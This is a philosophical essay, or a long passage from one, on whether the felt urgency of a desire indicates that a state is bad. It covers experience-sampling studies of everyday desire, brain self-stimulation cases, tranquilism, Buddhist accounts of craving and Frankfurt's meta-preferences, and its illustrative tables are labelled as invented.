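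St. Jules and Byrnes also disagree about attention. St. Jules points out that an unpleasant thought sometimes drives attention away from itself. For example, a man who dreads opening a tax bill may clean the oven instead. Byrnes treats this as a habit the man has learned because it is rewarding, and contrasts it with a headache, which he can't help noticing. Byrnes argues that if we attended only to what was rewarding, we would hardly ever think about a headache, so something else must be forcing us to attend to it. On his account, the man isn't suffering from the bill as long as cleaning the oven keeps his mind off it, whereas on St. Jules's account he might be, if the bill is still unpleasant and still driving him to clean.

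St. Jules notes that if suffering has two parts that vary separately, it has two intensities, and a single figure would require a rule for combining them. The choice of rule matters. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| State | Unpleasantness | Pull of desire | The two multiplied | The smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | 9 | 9 | 81 | 9 |
| Mosquito bite | 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
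| Apathetic gloom | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Ache that is easy to ignore | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules rank the gloom as less bad than the mosquito bite, so they can't be right as measures of how bad these states are for the person. St. Jules could say that the rules measure suffering and that disvalue is something else. Or he could give the gloom a much higher score for desire, since many depressed people do seem unable to stop thinking about how awful everything is. But then "desire" includes a hold on attention that doesn't push the person to act, and his view becomes very close to Byrnes's. Byrnes's account explains more easily why the gloom is bad, because it requires only displeasure that the person can't help attending to.

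### How bad an ignored discomfort is

Both men are defining suffering, but a discomfort might be slightly bad without amounting to suffering. Suppose someone wears a pinching shoe for eight hours and notices it for a total of 20 minutes. If the pinching is bad to degree 2 in each of those minutes, its badness adds up to 40. A burn that is bad to degree 60 for two minutes adds up to 120. The units are made up, and adding badness across minutes is controversial.

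If the discomfort isn't bad while it is ignored, the shoe's total is 20 × 2 = 40, and the burn is three times as bad. If each ignored minute is slightly bad, say 0.2, the other 460 minutes add 92, and the total of 132 is a little worse than the burn. If an ignored minute is as bad as an attended one, the total is 960, which is eight times as bad as the burn.

The last answer is the least plausible. It implies that distracting a child during an injection only hides the pain, when distraction seems to make the experience itself better. How the shoe would feel under attention is a fact about an experience the wearer isn't having. The first answer is right for a discomfort that drops out of experience completely, as the feel of a wristwatch does. But attention comes in degrees, and a person can be dimly aware of a sore foot while thinking about something else. The middle answer is the most reasonable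 for a discomfort that stays at the edge of awareness or lowers someone's mood.

By that answer's count of 132 a day, a year in the shoe would be about as bad as 400 burns. Someone who finds this absurd could say that an ignored minute is much less bad than 0.2, but the noticed minutes alone would still come to more than 120 burns. So they would have to reject simple addition as well, or accept that a faint discomfort can matter a great deal if it lasts.

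The answer also affects what share of bad moments come with an urge. Suppose the wearer feels an urge to loosen the lace only during the 20 minutes when they notice the shoe. If the ignored minutes aren't bad, every bad minute comes with an urge. If they are even slightly bad, only 20 of the 480 bad minutes do, or about 4%.

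## Strong desire that is not suffering

A pinching shoe or a low mood can be bad with hardly any urge to change it, whereas strong desire may involve a powerful urge to change a state that isn't bad at all. A woman waiting at an airport for her partner, who has been away for two months, might look up whenever the doors open and be unable to get through a page of her magazine, yet she would probably say she was happy. A single case like hers would be enough to refute Locke, but urgency is a poor sign of badness in practice only if such cases are common.

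### Desire in ordinary life

In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) collected 7,827 reports of desires from 205 adults, most of them students, in and around Würzburg, Germany. For a week, each participant carried a handheld device that beeped at seven random moments a day. At each beep, participants said whether they had a desire at that moment or had had one in the past half hour. If so, they rated its strength from 0 (no desire at all) to 7 (irresistible) and how much it conflicted with their other goals from 0 to 4. They also said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

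Participants had a desire at about half of the moments when they answered, most often for food, sleep or a drink. The average strength was 4.08, and they called 6.3% of the desires irresistible. They said 53.2% of the desires didn't conflict with their goals at all and 8.8% conflicted highly. They tried to resist 42% of the desires. Strong desires were no more likely than weak ones to conflict with a goal (correlation 0.0003), and participants didn't reliably resist strong desires more than weak ones.

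Hofmann and colleagues conclude that everyday desires are "largely unproblematic", meaning that most of them don't conflict with other goals. A man on a hot walk with a bottle of water in his bag has no reason not to drink, but his thirst may still be unpleasant. None of these ratings measured how the desire felt. The definition of desire covered both pleasure and relief from discomfort, so the reports grouped wanting a slice of cake with wanting to sit down when one's feet hurt.

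The results suggest that the strength of a desire and the trouble it causes depend on different things. Desires conflicted with goals more at work (an average of 1.58) than in other people's homes (0.87), but they were about equally strong in both places. A person may want a nap as much on a friend's sofa as in a meeting, but has more reason to stay awake in the meeting. Very drunk participants reported stronger desires than sober ones (4.85 against 4.11), even when the researchers excluded desires for more alcohol, but this is no reason to think that the things they wanted had become more valuable.

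Stronger desires were no more likely to be conflicted, but strength could still make a conflicted desire worse. Participants rated how far a desire clashed with their goals, not how torn they felt. A smoker who is trying to quit might give the maximum rating to both a faint and a fierce wish for a cigarette, because smoking would break his resolution either way, but the fierce wish is presumably much harder to bear.

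Participants in the same project also rated how happy they felt, and Hofmann, Diel and Seibel (2018) summarise the results in *Foods, Sex, and Drugs*. Among people who hadn't acted on their desire, those with a conflicted desire were considerably less happy than those with an unconflicted one. People who had acted on an unconflicted desire were happier than those who hadn't by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large difference. For conflicted desires the difference was only 0.13, perhaps because guilt and regret spoiled the pleasure.

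Locke could say that the large gain is simply relief from the uneasiness of wanting. To test this, we would need to know how happy people are when they want nothing, but participants who reported no desire answered no further questions. Suppose that happiness, on a scale from −3 to 3, averages 0.5 when people have an unmet desire and 1.5 after they act on it. Wanting makes them feel better if their happiness averages 0 when they have no desire, and worse if it averages 1, but the gain from acting on the desire is 1 point either way.

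In a footnote, Hofmann and colleagues guess that wanting something attainable and unproblematic may feel better than wanting nothing, while wanting something that conflicts with one's goals may feel worse. This seems likely, and researchers could test it by asking all participants how happy they are, including those who report no current desire.

### How imagining a thing pleases and then frustrates

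The woman at the airport probably pictures her partner coming through the doors. Kavanagh, Andrade and May (2005), in *Imaginary relish and exquisite torture*, put such images at the centre of their "elaborated intrusion" theory of desire. According to the theory, a desire begins with a thought that comes to mind without deliberate effort. A man writing a report might think of a cold beer because he is thirsty, hears someone open a can, or has been thinking about the weekend.

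If the thought brings enough pleasure or relief, he usually elaborates it. He remembers the bar round the corner and imagines the cold glass and the first mouthful. These images imitate some of what drinking the beer would be like, so they are briefly pleasant, but they make him more aware of his dry mouth and his lack of a beer. They also take up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, which slows his work on the report. As Hofmann and colleagues explain, elaborating a desire tends to strengthen it, and a stronger desire draws more attention, so the process can escalate.

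If this is right, a single desire can be pleasant one moment and unpleasant the next. It also suggests why Locke and Sidgwick could disagree about desire while both describing it sincerely. Someone who thinks about the relish will call desire pleasant, while someone who thinks about the lack will call it a kind of pain. The images occupy the mind in both cases, so we can't tell from how strongly a desire holds someone's attention whether they feel more pleasure or more frustration.

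The theory implies that elaborating a desire makes people notice what they lack. Locke might take this as partial support, but people can notice a lack without minding it. A man on his way to a good restaurant is often pleased to realise that he is hungry. The novel reader lacks only the ending, and she is about to get it. We should expect the images to hurt most when they draw attention to something already uncomfortable, such as thirst or loneliness.

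### What turns desire painful

Delay could make desire unpleasant by giving people more time to dwell on what they lack. Hofmann and colleagues found that desires that had lasted longer were stronger. Each step on a ten-step scale of duration, which ran from under five minutes to over five hours, went with about 0.18 more points on the strength scale. This could mean that waiting strengthens desire, or that weak desires soon fade and only strong ones last. Neither explanation would show that waiting makes desire unpleasant. People often enjoy looking forward to a holiday for months, whereas an hour's wait for water on a hot day is miserable. The difference may be that thirst gets worse during the wait.

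Sidgwick blamed obstruction for making desire unpleasant, but the evidence from gift cards and tics mainly shows that obstruction makes an urge stronger. The everyday reports could provide a better test. Participants acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist, and Hofmann and colleagues presume that outside obstacles, such as a lack of opportunity, explain the rest. Sidgwick's view would gain support if people who were unable to act felt worse than people who just hadn't got round to it, but the happiness comparison groups them together as people who hadn't acted.

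A low expectation of success may matter less than it seems, because it often weakens the desire itself. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that the same good causes a "violent" passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote. Few people strongly want to win a lottery they haven't entered. Hopelessness seems to hurt mainly when the desire persists, as when a mother longs for a dead child. Disappointed hope can also hurt, which may be why gamblers find near-misses less pleasant than clear losses. These cases suggest that losing an expectation is often worse than never having had one, but they are few and varied.

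There is better evidence that conflict lowers mood. Besides the everyday happiness ratings, Hofmann and colleagues cite a large body of research in which people find conflict between their motives unpleasant. But the ratings don't prove that conflict caused the lower mood. According to UChicago News' *Study finds lure of entertainment, work hard for people to resist*, desires for sleep and leisure caused the most conflict. Someone who longs for sleep in the middle of a shift is tired and has to work, and either could make them unhappy without any inner struggle.

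Wenzel (2026) notes that people with good self-control are happier on average and report fewer conflicts between their desires and goals, though they aren't necessarily better at resisting desires in the moment. We would expect this if conflict is a large part of what makes desire unpleasant. But Hofmann and colleagues found that such people also have somewhat weaker desires (an average strength of 3.88, against 4.20 for people with poor self-control), so conflict may not be the whole explanation.

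The woman at the airport has to wait, but she expects her partner to arrive, has no reason not to want this, and isn't failing at anything. Suppose the board now shows that the flight has been cancelled. She is suddenly miserable, though she may want to see her partner no more than she did a minute earlier. Someone who knew only the strength of her desire would not notice the change.

### Compulsion and brain electrodes

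The cases of a few patients with electrodes in their brains suggest that a person may keep returning to something despite great harm to herself even if she neither finds it wonderful nor is miserable without it, though we tend to assume one or the other.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays sensations. Doctors had implanted it to treat her chronic pain, but she found that stimulating herself with it also produced erotic sensations. According to a passage from the report reproduced in Boing Boing's *Brain implant results in non-stop self-stimulation* (2008), continuous stimulation at 75% of the maximum strength increased the pleasure, and she often added short bursts at full strength. She was strongly aroused, but the bursts didn't bring her to orgasm.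 She began to use the device compulsively, although she had several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat and developed neurological and behavioural symptoms.

She clearly got some pleasure from the stimulation, but it is less clear that the pleasure explains how much she used the device. Perhaps the arousal always seemed to be leading to something more, as a cliffhanger makes a reader start the next chapter. She may also have wanted relief from her pain, in which case her urge was partly a sign of a bad state. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how she felt between stimulations and whether she used the device more when her pain was worse.

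Portenoy and colleagues conclude from one patient that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. A single case can show that this is possible, but not how common it is or whether 'wanting' outgrew pleasure as it did in some of the animal experiments.

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an older report on two patients, is more direct evidence against equating compulsion with pleasure. It includes the patients' comments on the stimulation and concludes that people will stimulate some brain regions very frequently for reasons other than pleasure. How often someone presses the button is therefore a poor measure of how much they enjoy it. But those reasons could include relief from something unpleasant, which would fit Locke's view, as well as curiosity or an urge the patient can't explain.

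Three patients provide little evidence about ordinary desire, especially since all of them were under treatment. Doctors are also more likely to publish striking cases, and an electrode may activate many cells with different functions. But unlike the rats that kept touching an electrified rod, the patients could say what the experience was like.

### A push towards nothing good

Quinn imagines a man who keeps turning on radios but sees nothing good in having them on, which is a purer compulsion than any that doctors have found. Heathwood (2019) argues in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that if having the radios on were good for the man, he would have a reason to turn them on. So if Quinn is right that the disposition gives him no reason, turning them on does him no good.

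This is a problem for Heathwood, who thinks people are better off when they get what they want. The radio man seems to want the radios on, and he gets what he wants many times a day. Heathwood answers that "want" has two meanings. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to bring about, and what he wants most is whatever he would choose. In the sense of genuine attraction, he wants something when it appeals to him and he tends to look on the prospect with pleasure, and the more it appeals to him, the stronger the desire. Heathwood thinks only genuine attraction matters for well-being, so the radio man gains nothing.

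The distinction also applies to ordinary cases. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines that he has worked all morning and badly wants to go for a walk in the country. A depressed acquaintance who depends on his company sends him a note, and he reluctantly visits instead. In the behavioural sense he most wanted to make the visit, since he freely chose it, but only the walk attracted him. Someone who saw him hurrying there might wrongly think he was eager to go.

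Heathwood also describes a smoker who quits and then craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month. He resists every time, so in the behavioural sense of "want" he always gets what he most wants, which is to not smoke. But he would call it a bad month and never want to repeat it. Heathwood supposes that the man then dies of an unrelated aneurysm, so quitting never benefits his health. It seems he would have been better off smoking. On Heathwood's account, the month was bad because cigarettes appealed to the man throughout and he never had one, while not smoking held no appeal.

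The smoker's strong desire and bad month might suggest that urgency is a good sign of badness, but we can also explain the bad month by how it felt, since he was constantly struggling against a desire that conflicted with his plans. Another man might spend a happy month looking forward to a holiday, unaware that the travel company has already gone bankrupt. The holiday attracts him as much as cigarettes attract the smoker, and he will never get it, yet his month seems to have been a good one. A desire theorist could say that the misfortune comes later, when he would have been on holiday. Even so, the comparison suggests that the smoker's month was bad largely because of how his desire felt, and not just because it was strong and went unmet.

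A strong felt urge can come with or without genuine attraction in Heathwood's sense. He counts urges for water, sex or a cigarette as genuine attractions, but he says that some addicts feel compelled to take a drug without any enthusiasm for taking it. To find out whether an urge involves attraction, we have to ask whether the prospect appeals to the person.

Even a strong, genuine attraction to something doesn't show that a person will enjoy it. Heathwood considers someone who is attracted to a drug that turns out to have no effect. If they wanted it only for the relaxed feeling they expected, they gain nothing by taking it. If they are also attracted to the act of taking it, as some heroin addicts are to the ritual of preparing an injection, then on his theory they benefit a little from the ritual.

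We can infer even less about an object from a bare compulsion towards it. The radio man would reach for the switch whether the station was playing his favourite song or static. We can't infer much about his present state either. He might reach for the switch while chatting to a friend and feel no urgency. Or he might feel the urge, keep looking at the dial and lose track of the conversation. Even then, we wouldn't know whether he was uncomfortable, since he might find the urge slightly funny. If his friend held his arms, he might become frantic, and then his state would be bad, but we couldn't infer that it had been bad before his friend stopped him.

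A push towards something one sees no good in need not be unpleasant, even if it feels alien. Many people with real compulsions do find them distressing, but their compulsions usually waste time, embarrass them or prevent them from doing other things, so they have good reasons to resist. Quinn allows that the man loses nothing by turning on some of the radios. In those cases he has no competing goal, nothing stops him and he always succeeds, so the usual causes of painful desire are missing. He might still hate the feeling, but we would have to learn that from him, because we couldn't infer it from the strength of the push.

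Heathwood takes the idea further by imagining a being that has only behavioural desires. It plays chess to win, but winning doesn't appeal to it and it doesn't mind losing. He compares it to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Heathwood thinks losing wouldn't be bad for the being at all, except perhaps in the sense in which a lack of sunshine is bad for a plant, even though someone who watched it relentlessly pursue its opponent's king might think losing would be terrible for it. Someone who thinks achievement is good in itself could reply that the being is better off if it wins. But the benefit would then come from the achievement, and wouldn't depend on how strongly the being was disposed to pursue it.

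## Tranquilism: craving as what makes a moment bad

Heathwood's imaginary chess player tries hard to win, yet losing isn't bad for it, which suggests that a push doesn't make a state bad by itself. Lukas Gloor thinks that craving, one kind of push, does. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tranquilism* (2017), he claims that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change, and that the stronger the craving, the worse the moment. He uses "craving" to mean a conscious need to change something about one's current experience.

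On Gloor's scale, no moment is better than one without cravings, whereas a hedonist's scale runs from agony through a neutral point up to ecstasy. Someone in ecstasy, someone absorbed in a video game and a monk in calm meditation are all at the top of Gloor's scale if none of them needs anything about the moment to be different. Gloor thinks dreamless sleep is just as good. He values pleasure only because it fills our attention and displaces the tight shoes, thirst and worry that bother us much of the time.

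If he is right, craving is a perfect sign that a moment is bad, but only because craving is what makes it bad. This doesn't show that felt urgency in general is a good sign, since we would still need to know whether a given urge is a craving.

### What counts as a craving

Gloor describes two ways in which cravings arise. A person may focus on an experience they aren't having, as when a smoker thinks of the rush from a cigarette. Or they may focus on something unwanted in their current experience, such as an uncomfortable shoe or a pain so bad that they want the whole experience to end, whatever it takes. Gloor thinks both cravings are impulses away from the present, because the smoker who longs for the rush isn't accepting the moment as it is. Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that an impulse towards a result was quite different from an impulse away from the present.

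Cravings differ from preferences, which represent a person's goals and what she would choose if she had every option. She keeps her preferences while asleep, and she may not know whether they are fulfilled. For example, a woman who wants her brother to be happy may be wrong about whether he is. She can't be wrong in this way about a craving, because a craving is the feeling that something needs to change. It ends when that feeling ends, so it is unsatisfied for as long as it lasts.

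Some conscious desires aren't cravings either. Gloor separates need-based desires, which are visceral and often arise whether or not they are good for us, from reflection-based desires, which come from thinking about our goals. Cravings are need-based, while wanting a degree or a healthier diet is usually reflection-based. A desire can be both, and people can misjudge which kind they have. For example, a man who says he drinks at a bar only to get the courage to talk to strangers probably has a different reason if he drinks so much that he ruins his chances with them.

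### The sleeper and the daydreamer

Gloor imagines someone half asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable, with no need to get up soon. He learns that the most intense pleasure of his life is available nearby, but he would have to leave his blankets and walk through the cold for a minute to get it. The pleasure would last two hours, and he would remember none of it the next day. He might go because he has a goal of experiencing a lot of pleasure, or because he starts to imagine it and develops a craving. But if neither is true, Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine for him to stay in bed. A hedonist seems committed to saying that he is missing something good.

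Most of us can imagine staying in bed, but the sleeper's contentment shows only that nothing is wrong now. Suppose he learned that getting up would spare him two hours of agony the next day. He might be too drowsy to feel any need to move, but staying in bed would be a terrible mistake. So his lack of a felt need is poor evidence about how good or bad a later experience would be. Gloor could answer that the agony would be full of craving when it came, whereas nobody would ever miss the pleasure. That difference is real, but it supports his view only if something nobody misses can't be a loss, which is what he needs to show. The cold walk also makes staying in bed look more sensible. If the sleeper could have the pleasure by pressing a button beside the bed, it would be odder not to bother.

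Gloor also argues from how cravings end. A man at work imagines a day at the beach and longs to be there. A minute later he is enjoying a conversation with a colleague, and it no longer bothers him that he isn't at the beach. Gloor says that we are just as tempted to end a craving by distracting ourselves, or even by going to sleep, as by getting what we crave. We do the same with a headache when we watch television to take our minds off it. He concludes that the bad thing was having the need, not failing to fulfil it.

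This is a good argument against the view that the man is worse off during the conversation because he isn't at the beach. It is a weaker argument against hedonism, because a hedonist would expect him to benefit from exchanging an unpleasant longing for a pleasant chat. Distraction also isn't always as tempting as satisfaction, since the novel reader wouldn't want to stop caring about the ending. Gloor could attribute this to a reflection-based desire to find out what happens, but the reader doesn't seem to be reflecting much while she reads.

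Another objection is that if a craving is bad because it is a person's own verdict against the moment, pleasure might be her verdict in its favour. Barlassina and Hayward's idea that a pleasant experience commands "More of me!" is one version of this. Gloor replies that some pleasant states involve no such push. For example, people who feel contented after taking a sleeping pill rarely fight to stay awake and enjoy it. But they may give in to sleep because they can't prolong the feeling. One person who did try to stay awake on insomnia medication found the effort unpleasant enough to cancel out the enjoyment.

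### Craving in Buddhist thought

Gloor took the idea partly from Buddhism, and he suggests that tranquilism might seem natural to us if we had grown up with such traditions. The Buddhist view is more complicated than the slogan "desire is suffering". Harris (2014), in *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, explains that Indian Buddhists distinguished three kinds of *duhkha*, the Sanskrit word that translators usually render as "suffering":

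- Explicit suffering is unpleasant feeling, such as the pain of a stubbed toe or embarrassment.
- The suffering of change affects pleasure, which gives way to pain when it ends.
- Conditioned suffering affects every experience of an unawakened person, including neutral ones, because any of them may give way to pain at any moment and each helps to keep the whole process going.

On this account, craving comes from mistakenly treating passing things as if they could last and satisfy us for good, so the pleasant taste of an apple leads us to crave apples. An awakened person, who no longer makes this mistake, enjoys the taste without the craving but can still want to do things. Harris points out that the English word "desire" covers both greedy attachment and a neutral motivation to act, while the Sanskrit word for craving covers only the attachment. In an example he borrows from Paul Williams,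 the Buddha goes out to collect his daily alms without craving what he will be given.

Some Buddhist texts support Gloor's view of pleasant urges quite strongly. In one, the Buddha describes a leper who scratches his sores and burns them over hot coals, which gives him some enjoyment but makes the sores worse. Harris reads the enjoyment as itself a kind of suffering, rather than as a good thing that the infection outweighs. Other texts criticise pleasure only for its bad effects. In one, Bhaddiya, a king who became a monk, keeps exclaiming "what bliss" as he meditates. He explains that as king he lived in constant fear of losing his wealth, despite his guards. Nothing in his story implies that riches would have been bad for him if he could have kept them safe.

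Gloor's view also differs from the traditional account in two ways. Early texts describe the Buddha feeling pain from illness and from a splinter. Because he had no craving, this pain wasn't bad for him on Gloor's view, but the traditional account counts it as explicit suffering. And if an ordinary person has a quiet moment without craving, Gloor calls the moment perfect, whereas a traditional Buddhist would still count it as conditioned suffering.

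Harris argues that Buddhist texts contain no theory of what ultimately makes a life go well. They are compatible with theories based on mental states, informed desires or a list of objective goods, although they greatly restrict what each theory could include. So tranquilism is one way of developing a Buddhist idea, and someone could accept the Buddhist account of craving without accepting tranquilism.

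### Motivation with and without craving

Kaj Sotala, who writes about meditation and psychology, has tried to explain in more detail how people could act without craving. He thinks craving is one of at least two sources of motivation, and usually the most noticeable. On his account, craving makes the mind predict something false, such as "I am not in pain", which conflicts with what the person is feeling. The stronger the conflict, the worse the person feels. The conflict may also lead people to make poor decisions. A man who craves comfort may avoid even thinking about the dentist and put off making an appointment. Without the craving, he would still find the thought unpleasant, but he could weigh that against the benefit of healthy teeth and go.

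Sotala reports that meditation once left him without craving for a few hours, so he stood under the coldest shower he could get. He gasped, his heart raced and the water forced him to his knees, but he isn't sure that he ever felt uncomfortable. He got out because it occurred to him that staying might be unhealthy. If this is accurate, an observer would have thought he was desperate and been wrong about how he felt. But this is one man's report of an unusual state, and he says he reconstructed it largely from notes.

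When each of a person's eyes sees a different picture, she sees first one and then the other, as if her brain couldn't settle on either. Sotala based his account partly on this effect. A reader objected that the conflict doesn't make anyone suffer, and Sotala agreed that this was a problem for the theory as he had described it. Some conflicts between a prediction and the senses are painless, so something else must explain why craving hurts.

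Another reader doubted that craving is a separate kind of motivation. When the man decides whether to see the dentist, he weighs his dread of the drill against the appeal of healthy teeth, which suggests that the two motivations are of the same kind. On this view, a craving is a motivation so strong that it keeps him from thinking clearly. Sotala replied that craving and other motivation feel different in kind, but he accepted that this is weak evidence about how the brain works, since a large enough difference in degree can feel like a difference in kind.

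If the novel reader is right, tranquilism has some difficulty saying which motives involve craving. Every motive might contain a little, so even a calm wish to finish a degree would make the moment slightly worse, which is close to Locke's view. Or only motives above a certain strength might involve craving. Then her pull toward the novel would be more likely to count than the man's mild annoyance at his shoe, although the shoe bothers him and the novel doesn't seem to bother her.

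Sotala also mentions that how people react to obstacles can be a sign of craving, and this sign depends less on strength. Suppose a climber's best plan gives him a 10% chance of survival. If he isn't driven by craving, he concentrates on getting that 10%, but if he is, he may find the odds unacceptable and refuse to go on until he has a plan that doesn't make him think about dying. A test of tranquilism needs a difference like this, which we can observe without first deciding how bad his state is.

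### Whether the replies find craving or assume it

Critics of tranquilism look for bad moments without craving and for cravings that aren't bad. Gloor answers each of the usual examples, but his answers are convincing only if we can identify craving in a moment without first deciding whether the moment is bad. Otherwise he makes the same mistake as the PSA researchers, who used their test to decide who had the disease.

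A depressed person's apathetic misery seems the obvious example of a bad moment without craving. Gloor replies that she does crave a change, because she urgently wants to feel different, but her depression keeps her from acting on it. This is reasonable as far as it goes, and many patients would probably say that they feel such a need. But Gloor adds that if they didn't urgently want to feel better, we wouldn't call the feeling bad, so he would not accept any patient as a counterexample. If a patient said that she felt dreadful and had no need for anything to change, he would have to conclude that she was mistaken about one or the other.

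Happy anticipation is the standard example of a craving that isn't bad. A woman planning a holiday is full of enthusiasm for something she doesn't yet have. Gloor says she has no craving, because she doesn't need to exchange her present feelings for the ones she expects on holiday. We could check this by asking her whether anything about the present moment needs to be different, or by seeing how she reacts if it starts to rain while she is reading the guidebook. But Gloor infers that she has no craving from the fact that she is "already feeling good". If feeling good is enough to rule out craving, no pleasant moment can contain one, and tranquilism becomes hard to distinguish from the view that moments are bad when they are unpleasant. Gloor admits that people who often feel such excitement may find tranquilism less appealing.

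In *A phenomenological argument against a positive counterpart to suffering*, Magnus Vinding (2022) argues that no pleasant experience is the opposite of suffering, just as silence is the absence of noise and not "anti-noise". One difference he sees is that suffering carries a felt "urgency of change" and pleasant experiences don't. If a pleasant experience does contain such urgency, he says, one may argue that it is really a bothersome one. Gloor, by contrast, doesn't count a pleasant urge as a craving, because it is pleasant. Neither gives us an independent way to tell who is right, and they would disagree about the woman with the guidebook if she felt any urgency at all.

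Gloor answers the objection from intense pleasure differently, by accepting the implication that critics find hard to believe. Eating pizza may be more pleasant than eating potatoes, but he thinks it is no better for someone so absorbed in her potatoes that she wants nothing else. When we say the pizza is better, we are comparing the meals from outside, and she isn't comparing them. A critic can answer that a comparison may be correct even if nobody makes it at the time. A man who has never heard music doesn't miss it during a quiet evening, but the evening might still have been better with some.

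People find it especially hard to believe that mere contentment is as good as holding their newborn child or meeting a lost love after years apart. Gloor replies that much of the value of such moments comes from what they mean in a person's life, and that the same feelings would lose much of their appeal if someone produced them with false memories and trickery. This is probably true, but many people would still rather have an hour of artificial joy than an hour of looking at a wall without minding it.

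Knutsson (2022) defends the bolder claim that no experience even *feels* better than a completely undisturbed one. He responds to an objection from Tim O'Keefe, who imagines being well fed, warm and not thirsty when someone offers him a chocolate. O'Keefe greatly enjoys it, so he seems to feel more pleasure than before. Knutsson answers that a person can be fed and warm and still have all sorts of disturbances. His very long list includes boredom, restlessness, longing, effort, loneliness and low self-esteem, though he counts them only when they are unpleasant or bothersome.

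Knutsson claims only to have raised reasonable doubt about such counterexamples, and he has. But there are so many possible disturbances that we could hardly ever be sure someone had none, so his own claim is as hard to confirm as to refute. One partial test would be to give people chocolate both when they report many disturbances and when they report almost none. If chocolate feels good only because it removes disturbances, they should enjoy it much less in the second case.

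### A desire that someone enjoys and endorses

If urgency is only part of what makes a state bad, the novel reader's pleasure can outweigh the pull she feels, but Gloor can't accept this, at least for the evening as an experience, because he thinks pleasure adds value only by removing cravings. In the invented figures below, a hedonist rates each moment by how pleasant it is, and a tranquilist by how much craving it contains.

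| Moment | Pleasantness (−10 to 10) | Craving (0 to 10) | Value to a hedonist | Value to a tranquilist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecstasy | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Quiet contentment | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gripping novel, if the pull is a craving | 7 | 5 | 7 | −5 |
| Slightly pinching shoe | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

If the pull she feels is a craving, a tranquilist has to rank reading the novel below wearing the pinching shoe. Gloor might say that such a pleasant moment wouldn't contain so much craving, because the pleasure would drive it out. This may often be true of calm pleasures, but it is doubtful for exciting ones. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus, for example, was strongly aroused and still kept turning up the current.

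He could also deny that the reader's pull is a craving. She wants to know how the book ends, but she may not need anything about her present experience to be different. By this standard, she has no craving while she is absorbed in a page, and the moment is perfect, however strong the pull. If the phone rings, or she starts to resent the slow plot, she does need the moment to change, and it becomes worse. This seems the most sensible reply for a tranquilist, and it fits the idea that imagining a desired thing can please someone at one moment and frustrate her at the next. But he must then give up any close link between urgency and badness, because the pull may be equally strong before and after the phone rings.

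The pull can be a craving even if the reader approves of it, because Gloor thinks cravings arise without our endorsement and are bad with or without it. Suppose the reader chose this novel because she wanted a book she couldn't put down. If the pull is a craving, she got what she wanted and it made her evening worse. Gloor allows that people can have goals besides the quality of their experience, so a tranquilist could still think she chose well, but would have to appeal to something other than how the evening felt.

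## What people want to want: meta-preferences as a test

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own desires, such as wanting to feel the pull of a book or wanting not to want a cigarette. For Gloor, the novel reader's approval of the pull she feels makes no difference to how good her evening is. Her approval can seem to matter because an urge that someone is glad to have seems to express what she cares about, while an urge she would like to lose seems more like an involuntary reflex. If meta-preferences could identify the urges that are evidence about a person's good, we could keep using felt urgency as evidence and disregard the misleading urges.

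### Three addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such preferences in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have a desire a second-order one. He is mainly interested in "second-order volitions", in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a desire for their drug, to understand them better, without wanting that desire to make him take any.

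Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same physical condition, all of whom give in to the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always struggles against it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his desire for the drug began to fade, he would try to revive it.

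Someone who measured only the strength of these men's urges could not tell them apart. According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict identifies himself with the desire to refrain, so he can say that the force that makes him take the drug isn't his own.

Frankfurt was writing about free will and did not claim that second-order volitions show what is good for anyone. He said they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that people may form them capriciously. To use his addicts as evidence about value, we need to add the premise that what people want to want is what they value.

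The philosopher David Lewis defends a view of this kind in *Dispositional theories of value*. He defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He thinks valuing something means desiring to desire it, rather than believing or judging it to be valuable. On this account, the unwilling addict doesn't value the drug, however strong his urge is, but the willing addict does. Whether the drug is a value depends on whether we would want to want it under ideal conditions.

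The doctor looks like a counterexample, since he wants to want the drug but sees nothing good in it. Lewis could reply that the doctor wants the desire only as a means to helping his patients. A man who is curious about what it is like to crave heroin is a harder case, because he may want the desire for no further purpose. So wanting to have a desire doesn't show whether someone values its object or is only curious about the desire.

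### Whether a desire about a desire has more authority

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objects that Frankfurt's second-order volitions are only more desires, and asks why someone couldn't be a wanton about her second-order desires too. Suppose a woman wants a cigarette and wants not to want it. Suppose she also misses the person she was at twenty, and so half wants to be someone who longs for cigarettes. Her two second-order desires conflict just as first-order desires do. If she needs a third-order desire to settle that conflict, she may need a fourth-order one to settle any conflict among her third-order desires, and so on without end.

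Frankfurt had foreseen the regress, and says that a person can stop it by identifying "decisively" with a desire. For example, a man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can reasonably say that no further question arises about whether he wants to want this. Watson answers that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to consider higher-order desires. If the man's commitment gives the desire its authority, that authority doesn't come from the desire's level, and he could have committed himself directly to working without considering his desires.

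Watson seems to be right that people usually ask what is worth doing, and only occasionally which of their desires they would like to act on. A smoker typically decides that his health matters more than cigarettes, and so wants not to act on his urge to smoke. This meta-preference results from his judgement about what matters, so it can't be much more reliable than that judgement.

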